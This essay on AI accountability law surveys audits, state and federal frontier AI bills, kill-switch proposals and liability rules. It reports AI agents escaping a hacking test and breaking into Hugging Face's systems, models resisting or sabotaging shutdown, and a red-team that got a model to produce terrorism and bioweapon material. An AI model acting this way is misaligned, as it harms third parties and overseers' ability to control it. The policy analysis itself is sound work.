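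The accord could still do some good. A public promise by six named people gives journalists, shareholders and employees something to hold them to, and board members who have accepted responsibility for safety will find it harder to claim later that nobody told them. Auditors are the most promising part, but also the most dependent on details. Financial audits are useful because the law requires them, sets the accounting rules that auditors apply, and punishes auditors who help hide fraud. A safety auditor whom the company picks and pays, and who has no agreed standard to apply, has much less protection against pressure to approve.

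Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that as models grow more powerful, people understand less about why they act as they do, which makes oversight harder. If she is right, annual audits will miss much that is important.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Amodei had proposed something closer to continuous inspection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could examine a model during training and internal use, where the incidents of 2026 began, instead of receiving the finished version shortly before launch.

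Anthropic's July policy already sets demanding criteria for who should review its risk reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, no close personal ties to its staff, and enough independence to be candid. They may publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information. The trust must approve the reviewers. These would be good terms for embedded evaluators as well.

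The same policy shows how such an arrangement can fall short. Unless the trust asks for a review, Anthropic has to commission one only when both a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the risk. Reviewers get the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so the company can decide before it hears from them, and the policy gives them no power to delay a release.

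Two chief executives made the September pledges and can withdraw them, and the other signatories of the White House accord did not have to match them. As of 4 December, mandatory and continuous independent evaluation was still only a proposal in Congress, one of the leading ones listed by the Associated Press. To address Guirado's complaint, embedded evaluators would need the right to report their findings to a public authority that has the power to act on them.

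## Laws that require safety work and can stop a release

The White House accord and the pledges on embedded evaluators last only as long as the companies want them to. A legislature can bind companies either by regulation, requiring precautions before any accident, or by liability, relying on the threat of lawsuits to keep them careful. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell published the standard comparison of the two in 1984.

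### Regulation before an accident and liability after it

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when companies understand their own risks better than officials do. It also tends to be cheaper, because courts get involved only after an accident. Regulation works better when a company could not pay in full or would probably escape a suit.

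Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, from the same year, explains why neither tool gets the right result alone. Suppose a $60 million safeguard would prevent $100 million of expected harm at one developer but only $20 million at another, so ideally only the first would buy it. A regulator who cannot tell the two apart might require both to buy it, at a total cost of $120 million to prevent $120 million of harm. Under liability, if victims manage to sue only half the time, the first developer expects to save just $50 million in damages, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. Shavell finds that using both tools is generally better. The regulator can set a modest minimum for everyone, and the threat of lawsuits still gives the riskier company a reason to do more.

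Developers know more than officials about what their models can do, which is a reason to rely on liability. But a company can only respond to a risk it has noticed, and OpenAI's staff did not find traces of the July breach in their own logs until about a week after it began. Governments also know more than companies about likely attackers, and an office that collected reports from every developer would soon know things that no single developer knows.

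The other considerations mostly favour regulation when the harm is catastrophic. A developer may be unable to pay for the damage, and victims may never learn which model was involved. Transluce, for example, could not confidently say whose agents had tried to enter Library and Archives Canada, and a terrorist who got advice from a chatbot might leave no record of it.

Regulation costs money even in years without accidents, but there are few frontier developers to supervise. A federal draft bill from June 2026 would have given the Commerce Department's AI testing centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At $100 million a year, the centre would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.01 percentage points. This estimate excludes companies' compliance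 costs and any delays.

### State laws and the EU AI Act

California passed the first American law on frontier AI, SB 53, in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same basic template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 July, but Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026) had already reported the signing on the 6th.

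| Law | Whom it covers | Due before release | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations; the main duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework and a report on the model | Attorney general; no compulsory audit | $1 million per violation | No |
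| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | Much the same | A new state office and the attorney general; no compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same | Much the same | An independent auditor every year from 2028; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Organisations that verify or audit AI systems | No new duty on developers | The state oversees the auditors | None on developers | No |
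| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of models presumed to pose "systemic risk", above $10^{25}$ operations | Testing and risk assessment; under the code, a framework and a report on the model | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |

The three state laws legally require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which was previously voluntary, and the attorney general can seek a fine if they don't. The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer above the $500 million threshold. For a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million.

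State officials also get information the public does not. Illinois requires developers to send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California allows 15 days for most incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as the larger change, because earlier laws relied on documents the developers wrote themselves.

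None of these state laws lets an official block the release of a dangerous model. New York came closest. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act omits this ban.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its powers to enforce the Act against model developers began on 2 August 2026. Companies can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each new model before releasing it on the European market, but they don't have to wait for approval, so customers may be using a model before any official has read the report.

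### Federal proposals to stop a model

The US government has already used export law to force two AI models off the market. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. It did not have to meet a legal standard of catastrophic risk or persuade a judge before imposing them.

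Members of Congress and Anthropic have since proposed more explicit powers.

| Proposal | Status | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July; in committee | Secretary of Commerce | Its development, internal use or release poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulating privately since October | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
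| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced 23 July; in committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a serious incident |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Under negotiation in September, with no published text | The government, subject to challenge in court | It judges the model unsafe; details unsettled |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Policy outline | No one, as Crowell & Moring describe it | Developers would report incidents promptly |
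| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Congress, through the ban itself | Any release of superintelligence; advanced development until a new agency exists |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the FRONTIER Act's introduction on 23 July, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the bill to June. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill, had published a longer draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June, which probably explains the earlier date.

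#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations must publish a report when releasing it and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer that has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the department.

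The yearly audit checks only whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with limits as lenient as xAI's on lying could still pass. At least every six months, the verification organisation would have to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It would send its findings to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not withhold an unfavourable report.

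A developer meets the standard if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with no upper limit on that risk. An assessor who accepted Bostrom's figure of a 1,400-year life expectancy could approve a model with a very large chance of killing everyone. British nuclear regulators avoid this problem by treating some risks as intolerable whatever the benefit.

If the Secretary of Commerce thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, he can issue a provisional order suspending its development, internal use or release. He must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, except in an emergency. The order takes effect immediately and lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. He may then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it if he makes a new finding that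 the danger remains.

If the company waits until the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30, he has only five days left to issue the final order before the provisional one expires. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Before the final order is issued, courts can hear only constitutional objections.

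Breaking an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over 90 days. In an earlier example, a three-month delay cost a developer $5 billion, so such a company might find it cheaper to pay the fine. This makes the personal penalties important. Anyone who willfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require tests, outside evaluation and incident reports. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

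Under the FRONTIER Act, a secretary decides and the model is off during the dispute, while under Anthropic's draft it stays on until a judge is convinced. A delay of a few days could matter a great deal when a model is spreading through other people's computers. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but the department would still have to assemble technical evidence that the developer mostly holds.

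Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved. The Trump administration barred it from the Pentagon in February, then imposed the export controls in June, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports. A secretary who can suspend a model without a judge's approval might use that power against a company that has displeased the president. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this concern by making the emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft also bars every other federal agency from suspending a model. A compromise might let the Secretary act at once, with the order expiring after a few days unless a judge extends it.

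#### The other bills

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), companies would have to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their systems, and Homeland Security could order them to use it. The department would first have to find that an incident "has occurred", so it could not block a release because of a bad test result. But the act's thresholds are lower than those in most frontier laws. Unintended conduct that killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage would be enough, as would a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down.

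The Senate draft might come closer to giving the government a general power to stop releases. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, describes talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain models. The senators had not decided how much power the government would have.

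A proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring list several criteria in the proposal's definition of superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July. The ban may cover existing models if meeting one criterion is enough, but it may not cover any yet if a model must meet all of them.

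### The July breach under two of the bills

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, because developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to extend it to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The request covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did.

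The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied either. It covers companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, but an unreleased model has no customers or revenue. The Act also counts only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

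OpenAI's critics could challenge the second point, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on a test when they broke in. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so it could add unreleased models without Congress, but only Congress could remove the exception for tests.

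Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) calls the incident "the breach behind the bill", because Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. But the draft text is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so the drafters could hardly have had this case in mind when they wrote the exception. Some exception is sensible, because testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and a company that had to treat each instance of resistance as a national incident would have a reason to test less. Congress could keep the exception but stop it from applying once a model affects a computer outside the developer's control.

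The FRONTIER Act would very likely have applied if the unreleased model exceeded $10^{26}$ operations. Its list of critical incidents includes loss of control, with no exception for tests and no requirement that anyone be hurt. The definition requires that a model be "used" in interstate commerce, and OpenAI might argue that a model under test did not yet meet that requirement. That argument would be weak because the bill repeatedly mentions development and internal use.

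The reporting rule would have changed little in July, because OpenAI went public within about three days of finding the evidence, roughly in line with the 72-hour limit. It could have made a difference in May, when an internal team saw models reaching the open internet. If that counted as a loss of control, a term the bill doesn't define, the government would have heard about the problem about six weeks before the breach. Hugging Face might not have, because the reports are confidential and the reporting rules don't require the developer to warn a victim.

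An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The Secretary would have needed to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the actual losses were far below that. He could have argued that the next escape might be much worse, as Amodei did two months later, but a chief executive's forecast may not be enough evidence for a government that has to prove its case.

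### Federal law and stricter state laws

Most of the federal proposals would also pre-empt, or displace, state law. President Trump has argued since 2025 that the country needs one standard instead of fifty. A developer trains a single model for the whole country, so state rules about training could conflict in ways that state rules about local use would not. Trahan makes this case in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), but she would accept pre-emption only in exchange for a strong federal standard.

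Many of her allies disagreed with the bargain in the June draft, including the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but considered it harmful overall because of its pre-emption of state law.

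Readers of the June draft disagreed about whether it would override the three state laws. The Washington Examiner reported that it would not, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could. The July bill is more explicit, barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. Companies and states could still fight in court over whether "new" obligations include those in existing laws.

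On paper, the country would gain more from that exchange than it would lose. The FRONTIER Act would set a shorter reporting deadline than California does, require a stronger kind of audit than Illinois does, and create a power to stop models, a power no state has. State attorneys general could also sue to enforce the federal rules. Ordinary liability law and state laws on how businesses use AI would remain in force.

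Federal officials might write weak rules or never use their powers, and states could not then fill the gap. If a state sued a developer and the federal attorney general brought a milder case over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. The June draft limited this risk by ending pre-emption after three years, but the July bill has no expiry date.

The complaint about a patchwork is also weaker than it sounds, because the three state laws share a template and a developer that meets the strictest one has done most of the work for the others. Illinois's law also prevents a patchwork within the state by barring towns from regulating AI. More states may diverge later. On 19 November Trahan outlined a new version that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. This would leave companies with some of the inconvenience, but it would protect the public better if a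 future administration lost interest in enforcement.

### Rules that the companies help to write

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its rules that they serve the industry instead of the public. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Pritzker accuses many national politicians of being "captive to special interests". But Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed his bill before it passed. OpenAI has asked for a tougher law in California, and Anthropic has now drafted a national one.

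A company's support for a law doesn't prove that the law is bad. Developers know things about their models that legislators need to know, and careful companies benefit if less careful rivals have to take more precautions. Asking what a company gains from each clause, compared with the realistic alternatives, is more useful than asking only whether it supports the law.

Anthropic's draft would bind the company more than current federal law does. It would also replace some state rules, require a judge's approval before a shutdown and protect Anthropic from a repeat of the June suspension. In June, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. It is doubtful that the draft is strong enough to meet that condition. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading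 developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Verification organisations could also come to favour the developers they audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would choose its own verifier, and only a handful of companies would ever need one, so a verifier that lost OpenAI as a client might lose a large share of its income. The bill requires verifiers to disclose their funding and prove their independence, and a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Letting the Commerce Department assign verifiers to companies would remove much of the pressure to please the client.

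### Smaller developers

A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year is trivial for Google but could put a start-up out of business. Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by setting high thresholds. A company that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under the state frontier laws, and the heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act fall only on companies that have spent $10 billion on AI in three years.

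Read literally, the FRONTIER Act could treat a small company that downloaded and adapted a very large open model as a frontier developer, because it counts the computation used for the original training run together with any later fine-tuning (additional training). The company would have to publish a report on the adapted model and notify the government of serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The model's original developer is in a better position to assess most of its dangers, so Congress should clarify who has to report.

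High thresholds could eventually exclude dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. The department could relieve small companies of unnecessary duties, but it could not regulate a dangerous model below the thresholds unless Congress passed a new law.

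### Disclosure without approval

Publishing a safety framework doesn't by itself make a model safer, because a developer can set lax limits, keep to them and still comply with the law. The FRONTIER Act requires a company to publish its reason for any significant change to its framework within 30 days. A company that changed its policy eight days before a launch, as Anthropic did in May 2025, could therefore sell the model for three weeks before explaining the change.

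Disclosure helps when someone can act on it. An employee can compare the published policy with what managers are doing, and an attorney general can sue over the difference. Trahan told Hendrix that lawmakers can move on to other policies once they have "visibility into these models". Compulsory reports would also have shortened the delays that followed several of the 2026 incidents. These benefits come mostly from catching broken promises, so they are small if the promises were weak.

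Requiring approval before release would put the burden of proof on the developer, as in medicine, but the leading bills do not require it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can release a model as soon as it has published its report, and the Secretary has to justify any order to stop it. Officials would have to find good evidence of danger quickly, about systems they understand less well than the developer does.

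The strongest practical defence of this arrangement is that no regulator yet has a reliable test for deciding which models to approve. But outside verifiers would already be assessing the largest companies' safeguards, and Congress could require a favourable assessment before the release of any model above a set level of capability. Most models could still launch without one, so the rule would be narrower than general licensing. A bad assessment would immediately block the release of a model the rule covers.

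### The Congress that sits in January 2027

Lieu wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before 3 January, when any bill that has not passed lapses and must be reintroduced. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, which should help him in the new Congress if he fails in this one.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance her revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, will join the House and also wants federal safety requirements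 with fines.

Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to pass these bills, because Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end a debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take about eleven Republican senators and some 31 House Republicans. Trump has dismissed calls to slow the technology as "negative forces". A bill with a limited emergency power and some pre-emption therefore has a better chance than a ban on superintelligence, though losing Obernolte would make even the limited bill harder to pass.

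Until January 2029, a new law would also leave the power to stop a model with members of Trump's cabinet. The states may act sooner. Democrats won six governorships from Republicans, which will give them 30, and took full control of government in six more states. Unless Congress forbids it, those states could copy the Illinois audit requirement in 2027 or pass the ban on dangerous releases that New York dropped.

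## Who should answer: developer, deployer, user or executive

Frontier safety laws put nearly all their duties on developers, but a lawsuit after an accident can also target others. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, lists four parties behind a rogue agent: the developer that trained the model, the vendor that packaged it as a product, the business that gave it access to accounts, and the employee who set it to work, sometimes without telling anyone. The victim may also be partly at fault. According to *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026), legal experts think one incident could lead to several claims, including some against the company that was breached.

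### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions, and society spends no more on safety than it needs to.

The party that can most easily prevent harm depends on the precaution. Suppose that 10,000 businesses use the same agent. The developer could train it to respect other people's access controls for $2 million, while each business could build its own monitor for $5,000, or $50 million in all. The developer should clearly do this job. But an administrator at each business needs only ten minutes to limit which accounts the agent can reach, and the developer can't do that well because it doesn't know which accounts the work requires.

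| Stage | Who controls it | What that party can do cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Developer | Isolate the model, monitor it, train it to respect access limits |
| Release | Developer | Screen customers; decide whether to publish the weights |
| Packaging | Vendor | Restrict the agent's tools; require confirmation of risky actions |
| Setting up | Deployer | Grant only the access that the task needs; keep logs |
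| Daily use | Employee or other user | Give lawful instructions; stop an agent that misbehaves |
| Attack | Owner of the target system | Repair known weaknesses; keep backups |

The simplest case is an agent that breaks into another company during its developer's own tests, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The developer trained the model, built the test and set the task, so it is developer, deployer and user at once. Legal experts quoted by The Indian Express consider such cases relatively clear because there is no careless customer to share the blame. An outside testing firm might share it, but the developer chose the firm and can supervise its work. Hugging Face had to defend itself against hackers, but it could not have stopped the test because it did not know about it.

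In ordinary use, who should answer depends on what the customer did. Suppose a retailer tells its agent to collect competitors' prices, and the agent enters a rival's private database and damages it. If the retailer gave a lawful instruction and ordinary access, the developer could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If the retailer had switched off the confirmation prompts or ignored an earlier intrusion, it should pay most of the damages. Courts in most American states can divide damages by share of fault, but they need evidence to do so. The developer knows how the model behaved in tests and the retailer knows its own settings, but the rival knows neither. The rule will therefore work badly unless both companies keep records that a court can order them to hand over.

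A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital deserves more blame than anyone else, but he may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives evidence of the danger, reporting Senate testimony that a model had guided an attacker into the control network of a water facility. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can refuse requests, check identities and suspend accounts, and it should answer for an attack that such measures would probably have stopped. Making it liable for every crime committed with its product would be harder to justify, since some determined criminals will get past good safeguards. The panel that Keith describes also expected liability to be more difficult to establish when a user deliberately directs the wrongdoing.

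### Published weights and the missing culprit

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its later chances to prevent harm. It can't suspend users' accounts or see what they ask, and anyone can train the model a little further to remove its refusals.

Suppose a developer publishes a model, one stranger removes its refusals, a second trains it on examples of hacking, and a third uses the result against a bank. Investigators must first work out which model the attacker used, which may be impossible if no company holds a record of the requests. They must then decide whose contribution mattered. They could repeat the task using the original model with only its refusals removed. If that model succeeds, the developer's decision to publish mattered a great deal, because removing refusals is easy and any developer should expect it. If it fails, the second stranger probably supplied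 the dangerous ability.

This suggests a limited duty for the developer to test the model with its refusals removed before publishing it. Making the developer liable for everything that any modified copy does would come close to a ban on open models, since the developer could never reduce its exposure by withdrawing the model. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter against banning open models, which they say strengthen defence and transparency, though Amodei doubts this.

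The duty would also be hard to enforce abroad. Mindgard, a British security company, got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous material about terrorism and biological weapons. The test doesn't establish that the material would have made an attack succeed, but if such material did, American victims might win a judgment against Moonshot and never collect it. An American business that adapted Kimi K3 would be easier to sue, though one model bill on liability without fault would exempt such downstream deployers.

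### "The AI acted on its own"

The model itself can't be held accountable, because it owns nothing, a court can't jail it, and deleting it would punish only its owner. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, and more than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea. A company could give an electronic person almost no money and leave victims to sue it. Lawmakers could require insurance for each machine, but the owner would then still pay for the harm, as under ordinary liability.

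Contract law has mostly settled who answers for an AI agent. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 recognises contracts made by "electronic agents", a term that Baker McKenzie (2026) considers broad enough to include modern AI agents. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was responsible for giving a customer a wrong answer about a bereavement discount. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline to what the chatbot had told the customer.

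Dickinson Wright concludes that "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does". This is roughly right for contracts but too broad for accidents. The owner of a ladder doesn't automatically pay when it falls on someone; the victim usually has to show that the owner was careless or that the ladder was defective. If an agent counts as a tool, the company can't blame it as a separate wrongdoer, but someone still has to prove what the company did wrong.

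The gap is wider in criminal law. If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to help OpenAI, American courts could have attributed the employee's act and intent to the company. When a model breaks in, there may be no human intent to attribute. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, generally covers people who *intentionally* enter a computer without authorisation. No published account suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, finds that existing law may offer no clear-cut answer.

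Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who studies autonomous systems, told The New York Times that this creates "the possibility of victims without perpetrators". He also expects negligence to be hard to apply when a model does something harmful for the first time, because negligence depends on foreseeable harm. The foreseeability problem shrinks with each disclosure. After July 2026 a developer could hardly claim that a capable agent escaping a hacking test was unforeseeable, though it might still be surprised by a new kind of failure.

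Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI itself caused the harm, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Defendants can still use other defences, including that nobody could have foreseen the harm. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) commends a Stanford white paper that takes a similar position on civil cases generally, that a system's autonomy should not by itself leave a gap in responsibility.

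Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "the AI acted on its own". A company may mean that the AI is to blame, or that careful people could not have predicted or prevented the event. Courts should reject the first as a defence, but the second may be true, and a court has to look at the evidence. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit that is suing OpenAI in California over the breach, is arguing against the first when it says the company can't escape "just by claiming that 'an AI did it'". OpenAI's public reply is about its own conduct, and cites its technical report, its slower development and the model it held back. These all came after the breach, so they are little evidence of how careful it was before.

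### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October to close the gap in hacking law. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to the companies and people behind an AI agent. Operators would reportedly face both kinds of liability. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, describes the bill's main terms.

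| | Operator (whoever runs the agent) | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Knowingly runs the agent | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| What goes wrong | The agent "recklessly" causes hacking damage or loss | The developer failed to put reasonable safeguards in place |
| Consequence | Criminal and civil liability | Criminal and civil liability |

The operator's liability is unclear because the two summaries differ on what the operator must know. Under MeriTalk's, the operator must knowingly run an agent that goes on to cause damage, while under 葉's, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause it. The retailer in the earlier example knew it was running an agent but did not know that the agent would enter a rival's database, so it might be liable under the first reading but almost certainly would not be under the second.

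"Recklessly" is also an odd word to apply to software. In criminal law, people are reckless when they consciously ignore a serious risk, and a court would struggle to decide what an agent had consciously ignored. Hawley avoided this problem in the newspaper article outlining his plan, where, MeriTalk reports, users would be liable when *they* deploy agents "in a reckless way". The statute should likewise apply the word to the user's conduct.

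The bill requires only that a developer have "reason to know" its model can hack, so the published abilities of similar models might be enough to put the developer on notice. If the bill required actual knowledge, a developer could protect itself by never checking. Frontier developers already test for hacking, so few could deny knowing about the ability, and most cases would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable.

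Congress can't punish the July breach retroactively, but the case shows how the developer's part might work. OpenAI plainly knew that its agents could hack, since it was testing their ability to do so. Prosecutors could argue that relying on isolation alone was unreasonable after the warnings in May, and OpenAI could answer that it expected the isolation to hold. The same argument could come up in an ordinary negligence suit, but a criminal conviction could lead to prison.

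Criminal penalties for carelessness are usually modest. Under the Clean Water Act, a first offence of negligent pollution carries up to a year in prison. The hacking law allows up to five years for recklessly damaging a computer, but only after an intentional break-in. A sensible version of the bill would reserve long sentences for people who knew about a serious danger and ignored it, and leave carelessness to damages and fines.

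The federal and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. This power has had less attention than others, but it could matter most. A state could use it to ask a judge to stop a developer's tests after one escape, without waiting for another or proving a case beyond reasonable doubt.

But the bill covers only hacking, so a developer whose model helped someone make a biological weapon would face no new liability under it. Like other pending bills, it lapses on 3 January.

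### Contracts that move the risk to customers

Contracts, by contrast, are moving responsibility from AI providers to their business customers. Dickinson Wright quotes the updated Commercial Terms of one of the largest AI providers, which make a business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Software contracts also commonly cap the provider's liability at the past year's fees. With both terms in force, a firm that pays $50,000 a year and loses $5 million when an agent deletes its records would recover at most $50,000.

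Letting the developer and customer decide who bears the risk can make sense when the customer understands that risk and can bargain. A customer who can limit an agent's access more cheaply than the developer might accept the risk in return for a lower price, which would leave both better off. A bank may be able to negotiate this, but a dental practice has to accept the standard terms for a model it can't inspect. Lathrop GPM's *What Are Agentic AI Systems?* reviewed the terms of several agent platforms and found that most contained standard disclaimers and few addressed risks particular to agents.

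A contract also binds only those who signed it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which PYMNTS quotes, warns that such terms "do not bind consumers or regulators" and that courts may look at who really designed or controlled the agent. Hugging Face never agreed to OpenAI's terms for the test. If a customer's agent had attacked it instead, Hugging Face could have sued both OpenAI and the customer, and their contract would have determined only which of them bore the final cost. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that even between the parties, companies can't use their terms to escape the state rules that let people undo some mistaken electronic purchases.

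Hawley has another bill, with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, that addresses this. U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), known as the AI LEAD Act, provides for developer and deployer liability separately and has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". A rule against such limitations would help small customers most, because they can't negotiate them out of a contract.

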